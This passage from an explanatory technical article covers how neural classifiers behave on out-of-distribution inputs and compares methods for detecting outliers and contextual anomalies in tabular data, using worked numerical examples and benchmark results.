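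Kang and colleagues used eight datasets and three training losses. The shifts included photographs replaced by sketches, product pictures replaced by clip art, and reviews by new customers. To measure how far a test set was from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The OOD score was the average probability this classifier gave to the correct answer on the test set, which is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if they are perfectly separable. They then measured the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant guess. This distance fell as the OOD score rose, fairly consistently across datasets, losses and architectures.

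The experiments cover covariate shift but not unseen classes. To amplify the shift in the customer reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only those that the network misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the predictions closer to the constant.

One explanation is that, after training, each layer responds strongly only to the few directions that the features of training images occupy. The features of OOD images lie partly outside these directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal and the features shrink. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. If the features of a cat-dog classifier produce a logit difference of 4 and the biases favour neither class, its confidence is 98%. Shrinking the features to a tenth of their size reduces the difference to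 0.4 and the confidence to 60%.

Kang and colleagues checked the parts of this explanation separately. As they rotated digits or added noise to CIFAR-10 images, features in the later layers shrank, and a smaller share of each feature vector lay in the directions to which the next layer responds. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant guess. Smaller outputs alone would not explain all their results, because in networks that predict a number together with its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty grew on shifted inputs.

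Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Digits altered to fool the classifier had larger features than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, made it predict higher ages instead. The researchers suspect that the network treats uneven texture as wrinkles.

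A classifier that drifts towards a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs can still be very confident. If 99.9% of a bank's training transactions are legitimate, the best constant prediction is a 99.9% probability of "legitimate", so the classifier will assign close to that probability to transactions unlike any in its training data.

Kang and colleagues designed networks for which the best constant choice, meaning the same choice for every input, is to abstain. They trained the networks to predict a reward for each possible action: +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average reward of −3.5, so always abstaining is better. These networks abstained more often as the inputs shifted further from the training data, and they earned more reward than standard classifiers, which almost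 never abstained.

### Features that grow and features that shrink

The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes inputs scaled without limit, and they note that it does not directly apply to images because pixel values have a maximum. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited length. Within such limits, rotation or noise often makes the features smaller, so the biases dominate. When an input is scaled without limit, features that keep growing eventually make the biases negligible.

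Rocha and colleagues also consider both results correct. They limit their own claim of unbounded growth to networks that predict numbers and have no normalisation, because softmax probabilities cannot exceed 1. But a classifier's logits can still grow without limit, and its confidence then approaches 100%.

A mis-scaled column in a table nearly meets the theorem's conditions. Suppose t in the worked example is a weight in kilograms, and someone who measured in grams enters 4 kg as 4,000. The logit difference jumps from 1 to 1,999, and the confidence rises from 73% to a value that a computer rounds to 100%. Standardising the column, by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, does not prevent this, because the standardised values still have no upper limit.

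The theorem's argument doesn't apply when pixel values are limited, but networks can still be overconfident. When Hein and colleagues forced the pixels of their scaled noise images back into the valid range, the standard CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images.

Recent papers also disagree about whether features shrink on OOD inputs. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that networks trained on CIFAR-10 without labels had slightly smaller features on new CIFAR-10 images than on their training images, and much smaller ones on CIFAR-100. The same held with the two datasets swapped. But *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that across a range of ImageNet classifiers, natural OOD photographs tend to have larger features than ImageNet photographs, while some synthetic images have small ones. Kang and colleagues' mechanism may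 therefore not apply to near-OOD photographs, where detection most needs improvement.

For tables, the newest evidence concerns tabular foundation models. These networks are pretrained on many tables, often synthetic, and handle a new table by reading its rows as context. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) warn that these models can fail silently when the data shift. Their method for detecting such failures relies on the models' predictions being less certain for shifted rows, which fits Kang and colleagues' account better than Hein and colleagues'. The support for this is indirect. The paper's proof covers only extreme shifts, and its condition held on none of the ten datasets where it was checked, although a related measurement came out as expected on nine.

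### What "unpredictable" means

A trained network is a fixed function, so its weights determine its output even far from the training data. Given those weights, one can calculate which class it will predict in the limit as an input moves away from the data in a given direction. But it is hard to predict from accuracy on ID data alone how confident the network will be on a particular kind of unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier had an average confidence of 91% on noise, while Hein and colleagues' standard digit classifier averaged 46%, though the two kinds of noise also differed. High confidence is therefore only weak evidence that an input is familiar, though low confidence is still a useful warning.

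For tabular data, an analyst can catch some unfamiliar inputs simply by comparing each value with the range of its column in the training data before the row reaches the classifier. This check catches a weight of 4,000 kg, but misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as snow at 17 °C.

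## How are outliers found in tabular data?

A detector can find an unusual combination of ordinary values, such as snow at 17 °C, only by considering all columns together. Most outlier detectors for tables use the training rows to estimate where normal rows lie, and give high anomaly scores to rows in regions where training rows are rare. They estimate rarity in different ways, and each makes simplifications that cause it to miss certain outliers.

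### When low density is the best criterion

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point of low density, but whether a density threshold is the best rule depends on where the outliers lie. Let p(x) be the density of normal rows and q(x) the density of outliers. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, of all rules that wrongly flag, say, 5% of normal rows, the one that catches the most outliers flags the rows with the largest ratio q(x)/p(x). If the outliers are spread uniformly over the whole region, q(x) is constant, so the ratio is largest where p(x) is smallest, and a density threshold is the best rule. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that many classical detectors implicitly assume uniformly spread outliers.

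Real outliers often cluster. Suppose one gang commits most of the fraud at a bank and always uses the same trick. At point A, the density of normal payments is 0.01 and that of fraud is 0.001. At point B, where the gang operates, the densities are 0.05 and 0.5. The ratio of fraud to normal density is 0.1 at A and 10 at B, so a payment at B is far more suspicious, yet a density threshold flags A first. Whether outliers are evenly spread also depends on the choice of coordinates, since outliers spread evenly over weight are not spread evenly over its logarithm.

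The density p(x) is also unknown, and counting rows does not give a useful estimate of it. Dividing each of ten columns into ten intervals produces ten billion cells, so almost every cell is empty even in a large table. A detector must therefore rely on assumptions about the shape of normal data.

### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that normal rows form a single elliptical cloud. It measures how far a row x is from the mean μ of the training rows, relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Its square is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where the covariance matrix Σ holds each column's variance and the covariance of each pair of columns.

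Suppose a table contains people's heights and weights, both standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The row (2, 2) describes a tall, heavy person and (2, −2) a tall, very light one. Both rows are √8 ≈ 2.83 from the mean in ordinary distance, and no single value is extreme. For two standardised columns with correlation ρ, the squared Mahalanobis distance simplifies to (x² − 2ρxy + y²)/(1 − ρ²):

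- for (2, 2), it is (4 − 7.2 + 4)/0.19 ≈ 4.2
- for (2, −2), it is (4 + 7.2 + 4)/0.19 = 80

The gap is so large because height and weight usually rise together. The variance is 1.9 along the diagonal where both rise but 0.1 perpendicular to it, so (2, 2) is 2.1 standard deviations from the mean and (2, −2) is 8.9. If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, a threshold of 6.0 on the squared distance accepts 95% of normal rows, including (2, 2).

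For a bell curve, minus the logarithm of the density equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so both give the same ranking. For other shapes, the rankings can differ greatly. The cats and dogs from the first section have a mean weight of 12.25 kg and a standard deviation of about 8.5 kg. The 8 kg Maine Coon lies between the distribution's two peaks, where the density is low, but it is only half a standard deviation from the mean. An ordinary 4.5 kg cat is 0.9 standard deviations away, so the Mahalanobis distance ranks the ordinary cat as more unusual.

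Another problem is that outliers in the training data shift the mean and inflate the covariance. The ten noon temperatures in the weather table have a mean of 20.9 °C and a standard deviation of 17.8 °C, so the faulty 71.2 °C reading is only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. Even a reading of 7,000 °C would be less than 3 away, because no value among ten can be more than 3 standard deviations from their mean. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) instead uses the median and the median absolute deviation, which a single bad value barely affects. The median temperature is 14.2 °C and the median absolute deviation is 2.1 °C, so the faulty reading is 27 median absolute deviations from the median.

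### Nearest neighbours and the local outlier factor

Nearest-neighbour detectors usually score a row by its distance to the k-th nearest training row, with k often between 5 and 100. A small distance means that k training rows lie close by, so the density there is high. The method does not assume that the data has any particular overall shape. Among 1,000 training animals, the fifth-nearest neighbour of a 4.5 kg cat is typically about 13 g away, and that of the Maine Coon about 750 g, so the method correctly ranks the Maine Coon as more anomalous.

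The analyst still has to choose a scale for each column, and irrelevant columns add noise to every distance. Repeated outliers are also a problem because the copies lie close to one another. In *ADBench*, a benchmark of 57 datasets, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) copied the outliers in both the training and the test data until each occurred six times. The AUROC of detectors trained without labels fell by a median of about 16%.

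A single distance scale also works poorly when clusters have different densities. Suppose neighbours are 0.1 apart in a tight cluster and 1 apart in a loose one. A row 0.8 from the tight cluster is clearly not part of it, yet it gets a lower outlier score than ordinary members of the loose cluster.

The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around a row with the density around its neighbours. The row near the tight cluster is about eight times as far from its neighbours as they are from each other, so its factor is roughly 8. Rows in the loose cluster have factors of about 1. LOF misses groups of more than k outliers that lie close together, because each outlier's k nearest neighbours are other outliers in an equally dense region.

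### Isolation forests and one-class SVMs

An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate a row from the others. It builds many trees, often 100, each from a small random sample of rows. At each step, a tree picks a column at random and cuts it at a random value between the sample's lowest and highest. A row that ends up alone after few cuts gets a high anomaly score. Among the ten temperatures, the first cut falls between 2.1 and 71.2 °C. It isolates the faulty 71.2 °C reading if it falls above 24.3 °C, the next-highest value, which happens 68% of the time.

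Isolation forest works well for extreme values and doesn't need to compute distances. But each cut involves only one column, so it is weak at finding unusual combinations. With two columns, a couple of cuts can by chance isolate a combination such as (2, −2), but with dozens of columns the trees rarely cut the right ones in succession. *From Zero to Hero* (Ding, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on synthetic tables whose outliers had ordinary values in each column but broke the usual dependence between columns. Isolation forest averaged an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.849 for nearest neighbours.

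A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the training data. In its usual form, it scores each row x by its similarity to the training rows xᵢ, Σ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), and flags rows whose scores are too low. Training chooses the weights wᵢ, most of which can be zero. The analyst chooses γ, which controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, and ν, an upper limit on the share of training rows outside the boundary.

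The choice of γ can determine whether the method detects a gap in the data. Suppose there are two equally weighted training points, at 0 and 4. With γ = 0.1, the empty midpoint has a total similarity to the training points of 1.34, while each training point has 1.20, so the method ranks the midpoint as more normal than the data. With γ = 1, the totals are 0.04 for the midpoint and 1.00 for each training point, so the midpoint ranks as less normal. A very large γ causes the opposite error, because the boundary shrinks around individual training rows and excludes new normal rows. Without labelled outliers, there is no direct way to tell which setting is best.

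### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of several bell curves, each with its own centre and covariance matrix. The two-humped curve for cats and dogs was an example. The anomaly score is minus the logarithm of the density, so a row counts as normal if it lies close to any of the bell curves, relative to that curve's spread. Rows in the gap between clusters and the unusual combination (2, −2) both get high scores.

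The number of components is hard to choose. One component may cover a gap in the data and hide an outlier there if there are too few, while a component may fit a small group of outliers in the training data and make them look normal if there are too many. The covariances are also hard to estimate in wide tables, because with 100 columns each component has 5,050 separate variances and covariances. One remedy is an ensemble, which fits many mixtures with different numbers of components, discards those that describe held-out rows poorly, and averages the scores of the rest, but fitting so many mixtures is slow.

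### Models pretrained on synthetic outliers

With all of these detectors, someone has to choose a method and its settings, usually without labelled outliers to compare the options on. Tabular foundation models avoid this choice by learning from millions of artificial tables in which every outlier is labelled.

Shen, Wen and Akoglu (2024) introduced the first such model for outlier detection in *FoMo-0D*. To make each training table, they draw a random Gaussian mixture with up to 5 components and 100 columns. Normal rows come from this mixture, excluding its most extreme 10%. Outliers come from a copy of the mixture with the variances multiplied by 5 in a random subset of columns, and only rows outside the normal region are used. A transformer reads between 500 and 5,000 normal rows as context and predicts whether each further row is an outlier. Training adjusts its weights to reduce errors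 in these predictions. Pretraining used 200,000 batches of eight tables each.

After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. To score a new table, the user supplies its normal rows as context together with a test row, and a single pass through the network returns the probability that the test row is an outlier. This takes 7.7 milliseconds per row on average. The network approximates a Bayesian calculation that averages over all the mixtures that could have produced the context rows, giving more weight to those that fit the rows better.

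OutFormer, by Ding, Wen and colleagues, adds two families of synthetic tables. In the first, random equations compute some columns from others, and an outlier arises when one column gets unusually large noise or when a link between columns is missing or reversed. The second uses copulas, which separate the distribution of each column from the dependence between columns. Flipping a value's rank within its column from high to low breaks the dependence without creating an extreme value. In the earlier example, flipping the second column turns (2, 2) into (2, −2).

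Training on a simple mix of the three families gave a lower ADBench score (0.898) than training on Gaussian mixtures alone (0.920). Training on the mix raised the score to 0.926 once the procedure favoured tables that were neither too easy nor too hard for the model at that stage. OutFormer also averages 50 passes, each with a different random selection of context rows and columns. Like FoMo-0D, it needs no retraining for a new table.

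Detectors trained on synthetic outliers depend on the type of outlier used, much as classical detectors depend on the assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed. Ding and colleagues showed this by retraining FoMo-0D on one type of outlier at a time. A model trained only on outliers with broken dependence between columns had an AUROC of 0.994 on new outliers of that type, but 0.748 on the Gaussian type. A model trained only on extreme values from copulas had an AUROC of 0.646 on tables with altered links between columns, where plain nearest neighbours reached 0.980.

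TabPFN-OD adapts TabPFN, a foundation model for ordinary prediction tasks, to predict each column from the others, and uses the average error as the anomaly score. In the height and weight example, the best linear prediction of either column is 0.9 times the other, so the error in each column is 0.2 for (2, 2) and 3.8 for (2, −2). TabPFN-OD is slow on wide tables because it makes a separate prediction for each column.

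These models also give little indication of why a row is unusual. *FoMo-X* (Klüttermann, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) added outputs to FoMo-0D that estimate how severe an outlier is and how uncertain the model is about it, but these do not identify the responsible columns. Diop's detector identifies them because it searches for directions in which a row is extreme, such as height minus weight for the row (2, −2).

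### Each detector does best on its own kind of outlier

Han and colleagues tested this on synthetic outliers of four types. They fitted a model to the normal rows of a real dataset, discarded the real outliers and generated new ones:

| Type | How the outliers arise | Best detector without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Uniform draws over each column's whole range, slightly widened | Nearest neighbours |
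| Local | Gaussian mixture with its covariances multiplied by 5 | LOF |
| Dependency | Each column drawn independently of the others | Nearest neighbours |
| Clustered | Gaussian mixture with its means multiplied by 5 | One-class SVM |

The global outliers are almost exactly the uniform case in which a density threshold is optimal, and nearest-neighbour methods approximate such a threshold. For the local outliers, if the clusters are well separated, the logarithm of q(x)/p(x) equals a constant plus 0.4 times the squared Mahalanobis distance from the row's own cluster. The best rule therefore uses distance relative to that cluster's spread, which is close to what LOF measures. LOF did poorly on the clustered outliers, as its reliance on neighbours would suggest.

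On the 57 real datasets, none of the 14 detectors trained without labels was significantly better than all the others. Labels helped more than the choice of detector. With only 1% of the outliers labelled, most methods designed for partial labels beat the best detector trained without labels. But on the synthetic local, global and dependency outliers, most methods trained with labels did worse than the best detector trained without them. A few labelled examples apparently give little information about outliers that can lie in many directions.

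### A trivial baseline on ADBench

In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately simple detector called Quantiles. It scores each row by the share of columns in which the row's value is below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile of the training data. They compared it on ADBench with a one-class SVM and three deep-learning detectors. Quantiles had the second-best average rank of the five, behind the deep-learning method DTE, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

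Yet Quantiles cannot detect unusual combinations of values. In the height and weight example, the cutoffs for bell-shaped columns are about ±1.64, so (2, 2) and (2, −2) both get the maximum score of 1. Quantiles also fails if the normal rows form a ring of radius 3 around (0, 0) and an outlier lies at the centre. The outlier has a middling value in both columns, so it scores 0. Its Mahalanobis distance is also 0. Nearest neighbours easily detects it, because every training row is 3 away from it, while rows on a well-populated ring have much closer neighbours.

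A method can rank high on ADBench without being able to detect unusual combinations of values, as Quantiles does. Quantiles may still be moderately worse than the deep methods, because a comparison of five methods on 57 datasets can miss differences of that size.

In *MACRODATA*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) noticed that three seemingly different methods, DTE, nearest neighbours and FoMo-0D, did well on ADBench, and they offer an explanation. DTE treats each row as a normal row plus Gaussian noise and estimates the amount of noise. If a row with d columns is at a distance D from its nearest training row, the most likely noise variance is about D²/d, so ranking rows by their estimated noise is the same as ranking them by D. The simplest version of DTE, DTE-NP, uses the average squared distance to the k nearest neighbours. FoMo-0D's synthetic outliers are also Gaussian noise, though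 only in some columns.

Ding and colleagues conclude that ADBench mostly contains global outliers that resemble noise and stand out in many columns at once. They infer this from which methods succeed and did not examine the outliers directly, but the success of Quantiles fits the same explanation. They also criticise ADBench for including near-duplicate datasets, datasets on which most methods exceed an AUROC of 0.9, and datasets on which most methods barely beat chance. Researchers still rely on ADBench. Diop, for example, reports that his detector matches 16 others in AUROC on 47 of its datasets.

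### Fourteen methods on 2,446 datasets

Their replacement, MacrOData, consists of three collections. OddBench has 790 real tables with labelled problems such as fraud, failures and defects. OvRBench has 856 real classification tables in which one class counts as normal and a sample of the others as outliers. SynBench has 800 synthetic tables. In all three collections, the detectors train on normal rows only.

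The table shows average ranks among the 14 methods, so lower is better. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends more than AUROC does on whether the highest-scoring rows are outliers.

| Method | All, AUPRC | All, AUROC | OddBench, AUROC | OvRBench, AUROC | SynBench, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | 4.84 | 4.97 | 5.62 | 6.15 | 3.30 |
| Gaussian-mixture ensemble | 4.88 | 4.76 | 5.73 | 5.66 | 3.09 |
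| TabPFN-OD | 5.22 | 5.21 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 3.36 |
| Nearest neighbours, average squared distance (DTE-NP) | 6.12 | 5.72 | 5.44 | 5.85 | 5.84 |
| LOF | 6.20 | 6.41 | 7.14 | 7.04 | 5.18 |
| FoMo-0D | 6.20 | 6.67 | 7.02 | 7.74 | 5.34 |
| Nearest neighbours, k-th distance | 6.68 | 6.22 | 6.10 | 6.01 | 6.52 |
| One-class SVM | 8.15 | 8.91 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 11.30 |
| Isolation forest | 9.56 | 8.81 | 7.43 | 7.30 | 11.42 |

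OutFormer ranked first by AUPRC, and the Gaussian-mixture ensemble ranked first by AUROC. But OutFormer was significantly better than every other method on both measures in a statistical test that accounts for the size of the differences. The deep methods that must be trained on each table mostly did worse than the classical ones, partly because the deep methods' results vary so much with their settings.

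OutFormer's lead over nearest neighbours is less convincing on real data. SynBench uses the same families of synthetic tables as OutFormer's pretraining, and OutFormer's four developers also helped build the benchmark. On both real collections, averaging squared distances to the nearest neighbours gives a slightly better AUROC rank than OutFormer. *From Zero to Hero* reports that OutFormer, nearest neighbours and TabPFN-OD were statistically tied by AUROC on more than 1,500 real datasets, but OutFormer was significantly ahead of both by AUPRC. Its advantage thus seems to lie mainly among the rows it scores as most anomalous, which matter most to a fraud team that can investigate only a few cases.

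The results for classical methods are averages over many settings. This is a reasonable estimate of what users get if they cannot tune a detector, but a good default can do better than the average. In Shen and colleagues' tests on ADBench, nearest neighbours had an average rank (lower is better) of 9.0 with the recommended k of 5, and 11.1 when averaged over several values of k.

Current detectors also have much room for improvement. A random forest, an ordinary classifier that builds many decision trees, consistently beat OutFormer when trained on labelled outliers. The comparison somewhat favours the random forest, because the benchmark includes only datasets on which such a classifier achieves an AUROC of at least 0.6. Still, it shows that these tables contain information about the outliers that current detectors fail to use without labels.

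### What an average rank leaves out

Even testing on 2,446 datasets cannot establish one best detector, because the ranking depends on the mix of outliers. On SynBench's Gaussian tables, OutFormer has an average AUPRC rank of 1.34, where 1 is best, and TabPFN-OD has 8.40. On tables with altered links between columns, TabPFN-OD ranks better, at 3.10 compared with 6.76 for OutFormer, even though OutFormer's pretraining included such outliers.

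Röchner and colleagues therefore propose separate benchmarks for groups of applications with similar requirements, such as the type of outlier, how common outliers are and whether a missed outlier is worse than a false alarm. Labels such as "medical" are too broad, since two medical datasets may require entirely different detectors. Their proposal would make results more useful, but it requires knowing which type of outlier to expect in an application. Even when the type is known, the evidence can conflict. LOF was best on Han and colleagues' synthetic local outliers, but Röchner and colleagues cite another comparison in which nearest neighbours did best on datasets with local outliers.

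An analyst who knows which types of outlier matter can use Han and colleagues' procedure to test detectors on their own table. The analyst fits a model to the normal rows, generates outliers of the relevant type and sees which detector finds them. For the height and weight table, shuffling one column would show that Quantiles cannot find mismatched pairs. The test does not measure how well a detector finds types of outlier that the analyst did not generate.

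## How is a value detected that is unusual only in its context?

The detectors in the previous section compare each row with all the training rows. Detecting a contextual anomaly requires comparing the row with others from similar circumstances. Suppose a weather station's noon temperatures average 1 °C in January and 24 °C in July, with a standard deviation of 4 °C in each month. The table shows how unusual a reading of 20 °C is under each comparison.

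| Compared with | Mean | Standard deviation | Position of 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and July together | 12.5 °C | 12.2 °C | 0.6 standard deviations above the mean |
| January | 1 °C | 4 °C | 4.75 above |
| July | 24 °C | 4 °C | 1 below |

If each month's temperatures follow a bell curve, about one January reading in a million is 20 °C or higher, while 16% of July readings are below 20 °C. The pooled standard deviation is large because the variance of the pooled data is the average variance within the months, 16, plus the variance between their means, 132. In *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this decomposition to argue for modelling each context separately. This removes the variance between the means, so smaller deviations stand out.

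### Why adding the context as a column is not enough

A detector could treat the month as another column, but it may not learn how month and temperature are related. If the months are numbered 1 to 12, temperature rises until July and then falls, so its linear correlation with the month is weak. The Mahalanobis distance uses only linear correlations between columns, so it would mostly miss this relationship.

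Even a perfect density model of all columns can give a row a low density merely because its context is rare, since the joint density of a context c and a behaviour y is p(c, y) = p(c) p(y | c). Suppose the station was usually closed in winter, and January accounts for 0.1% of the rows and July for 10%. The negative natural logarithm of the joint density is then 9.2 for an exactly average January reading and 9.1 for a July reading of 36 °C, which is three standard deviations above the July average, so the detector would flag the normal January reading first.

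In *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025) trained an isolation forest on the ages and simulated heights of girls, most of them young. It missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age, and flagged others just because the data included few girls of their age.

### Modelling behaviour given the context

In the general method, the analyst splits the columns into context c, such as the month, and behaviour y, such as the temperature. A model then learns p(y | c), the distribution of the behaviour in each context. The anomaly score measures how improbable y is given c, regardless of how rare c itself is.

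In the simplest version, a regression predicts y from c, and the score is the prediction error divided by the standard deviation of the errors. Medical statisticians have long used this approach to judge whether a child's height is unusual for its age and sex. But using a single standard deviation for all contexts can mislead. Suppose the errors in predicting temperature had a standard deviation of 2 °C in July and 6 °C in January. The pooled standard deviation would be about 4.5 °C, so a July reading 8 °C below its prediction would appear to be 1.8 standard deviations from normal instead of 4.

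If the density p(y | c) is used directly as a score, the score or the threshold still has to be adjusted to the spread in each context. For example, if one bank customer's payments have a standard deviation of €4 and another's €40, the second customer's most typical payment has the same density as a payment 2.1 standard deviations from the first customer's mean.

### From Gaussian mixtures to quantiles

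In *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2007) worried that people stop using detection software that reports too many unremarkable points. Their method fits one Gaussian mixture to the context columns and another to the behaviour columns, then learns which behaviour clusters go with which context clusters. For example, winter dates would go with a cluster of low temperatures, so 20 °C in January would get a low probability.

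ROCOD (2016) compares a row's behaviour with the average among rows in similar contexts and with the prediction of a regression trained on all rows, rather than with Gaussian clusters. But an average can describe normal behaviour poorly. If a machine runs equally often at 20 and 80 bar, the average is 50 bar, a pressure that never occurs.

*Explainable contextual anomaly detection using quantile regression forests* (Li and van Leeuwen, 2023) therefore estimates the percentiles of y in each context. It uses a quantile regression forest, which finds training rows with similar contexts and keeps all their values of y, whereas an ordinary regression forest averages them. The paper's detector, QCAD, scores a value by the width of the percentile interval it falls into. In the January example, the 50th and 51st percentiles are 0.1 °C apart, while the 98th and 99th are 1.1 °C apart, so a value between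 the 98th and 99th scores higher. QCAD adds up the scores of all behaviour columns, and the individual scores show which column contributed most.

More flexible models are not always better. Bindini and colleagues tested detectors on five tables in which they had shifted some behaviour values at random. A linear regression with a single standard deviation had a higher AUROC than QCAD on three tables, but a far lower one on another (0.82 against QCAD's 0.96).

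### A conditional autoencoder

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a row into a short vector and reconstructs the row from it. It is trained on mostly normal rows, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. King and colleagues condition the autoencoder on one context column. Each context value has its own learned vector, which the encoder receives along with the behaviour columns. The decoder receives the compressed row and the context vector, and reconstructs only the behaviour columns. To make errors comparable across contexts, they divide each row's error by the largest training error in its context.

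Across eight tables, an autoencoder that used context had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.760 for the same kind of autoencoder without context. The best of seven other detectors averaged 0.769. Most of the gain from context came from one small table about solar flares (1,066 rows), where the AUROC rose from 0.678 to 0.895. Context also raised the AUROC on three other tables, made no difference on two and lowered it on two.

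One weakness of this design is that the encoder receives the value being tested. If it passes on "20 °C" accurately, the decoder can reproduce that value even for January. For this reason, *Context-Aware Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) argues that supplying the context as an extra input helps little, and instead trains a separate decoder for each context.

### Flow-CAD

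*Flow-CAD* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching, a technique for training networks to turn random noise into realistic data. For a training row with behaviour b, it draws a random vector z and follows the straight path from z to b. The position at time t, between 0 and 1, is (1 − t)z + tb, and the velocity is always b − z. A network learns to predict the velocity from the position, the time and the context.

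Flow-CAD scores a new row by the error in these predictions. At t = 0, the network's input is only the noise and the context, so its best prediction is the average behaviour in that context minus z. If z = 0, it predicts a velocity of 1 for January and 24 for July. The true velocity for a reading of 20 °C is 20, so the error is 19 in January and 4 in July. Later positions on the path also contain information about b, so the errors there can also show whether several behaviour columns fit together.

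Flow-CAD repeats this at 256 points, 16 on each of 16 random paths. It divides each column's error by that column's median absolute deviation, caps the result at 10 so that no single column dominates, and adds the results across columns. Even a typical row has some error, because the network cannot predict exactly where the path leads. If a single column follows a standard bell curve and has the value b, an ideal network's expected squared error before scaling and capping is (π/4)(1 + b²), which grows with distance from the mean.

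Li and colleagues also built a test in which the wrong context can be detected only by looking at three behaviour columns together. An even number of negative values is normal in one context and an odd number in the other, while any one or two columns look the same in both. Flow-CAD gave the higher score to the wrong context in every test pair. A network that predicted only the average behaviour got 46% of the pairs right, and a version of Flow-CAD that modelled each column separately got 50%.

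The main experiment compared Flow-CAD with 13 other detectors on 20 real tables. The researchers scaled each column to between 0 and 1 and, in randomly selected rows, shifted every behaviour column up or down by 0.1 to 0.5. Flow-CAD had the best average rank by AUPRC, 1.90 against 2.30 for QCAD. Their average ranks by AUROC were almost equal, at 2.05 and 2.10, and each scored higher than the other on ten tables. Flow-CAD also scored rows faster, because QCAD has to find similar rows and estimate percentiles anew for every row.

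Some of these artificial anomalies were not really contextual. HBOS, which describes each column separately and ignores context, had the best AUPRC on four of the five tables with the most behaviour columns, presumably because so many values in the same row had shifted at once. The 13 methods compared with Flow-CAD did not include the simple regression that did well in Bindini and colleagues' tests, so it is unclear how much Flow-CAD's complexity improves detection on ordinary tables.

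### A separate threshold for each context

A simpler option is to keep an ordinary detector and vary only its threshold by context. The maritime study tried this with an autoencoder trained on the tracks of fishing vessels. The context was the vessel's type and its reported status, such as "engaged in fishing" or "at anchor". The global threshold was five standard deviations above the average reconstruction error, and each context's threshold was calculated the same way from the errors in that context.

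The global threshold flagged 234 of the 108,220 test tracks, and the context-specific thresholds flagged 292. Only 156 tracks were flagged by both, leaving 78 flagged only by the global threshold and 136 only by the context-specific ones. In two contexts where vessels mostly travel in straight lines, which are easy to reconstruct, the specific thresholds were 25% and 36% below the global one. In a context where ocean currents cause irregular movements, the specific threshold was 25% above the global one.

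The study attributes the differences to the global threshold missing anomalies and raising false alarms. But the tracks had no labels, so the counts show only that the choice of threshold matters, not which threshold is more accurate.

### Who chooses the context?

The analyst usually chooses which variables count as context. In Li and van Leeuwen's example, a forest-fire detection system needs the latitude and date to judge whether a temperature is normal, but should not flag a reading because its latitude or date is unusual. Flow-CAD also requires the user to specify the context columns.

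Adding a column to the context may hide an anomaly if the fault can also affect that column. For example, suppose a thermometer in direct sunlight reads 20 °C in January. If the context includes a second thermometer beside it, the reading looks normal because both show the same temperature.

King and colleagues automate the choice of context column. They briefly train a model with each candidate column as the context, then select the one with the lowest loss on mostly normal validation data. The loss includes −ln p(c) so that models with different context columns can be compared. This method requires no labelled anomalies, but a column that helps describe normal data may not help find anomalies. On a table of songs, the method chose loudness, which lowered the AUROC from 0.697 without context to 0.665. The best column, a measure of how cheerful a song sounds, would have given 0.711, but identifying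 it required labels.

The context can also be wrong. A ship may report that it is travelling while its track shows that it is fishing, and a reading of 20 °C dated January may be a July reading with a mistyped date. A low p(y | c) is a sign that the context and behaviour do not match, but it is not enough to determine which of them to correct.

### Rare and unseen contexts

With only four January readings, the estimated mean has a standard error of 2 °C, and the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 40%. Thresholds are also less reliable when they are set from few scores. If the threshold is the highest of ten normal scores, a new normal row has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding it, compared with 1 in 1,001 for the highest of a thousand. King and colleagues' scaling by the largest training error therefore tends to inflate scores in rare contexts.

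One remedy is to borrow data from similar contexts. For example, a regression can use readings from 14 and 16 January to predict the temperature on the 15th. The maritime study discarded the rarest contexts and let some of the others share a decoder. Reducing the number of decoders from 25 to 20 changed the number of flagged tracks only from 347 to 352, with an overlap of 86%.

Bindini and colleagues instead estimate how reliable each score is. They use Gaussian processes, regression models whose uncertainty grows where training data are sparse, to predict both the mean and the standard deviation of y. This gives each row a range of plausible scores, and the detector can abstain if the range is wide. On a table of concrete mixtures, abstaining on the 5% of rows with the widest ranges gave an AUROC of 0.92 on the rest, compared with 0.86 when the detector abstained on the 5% whose contexts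 an isolation forest rated most unusual.

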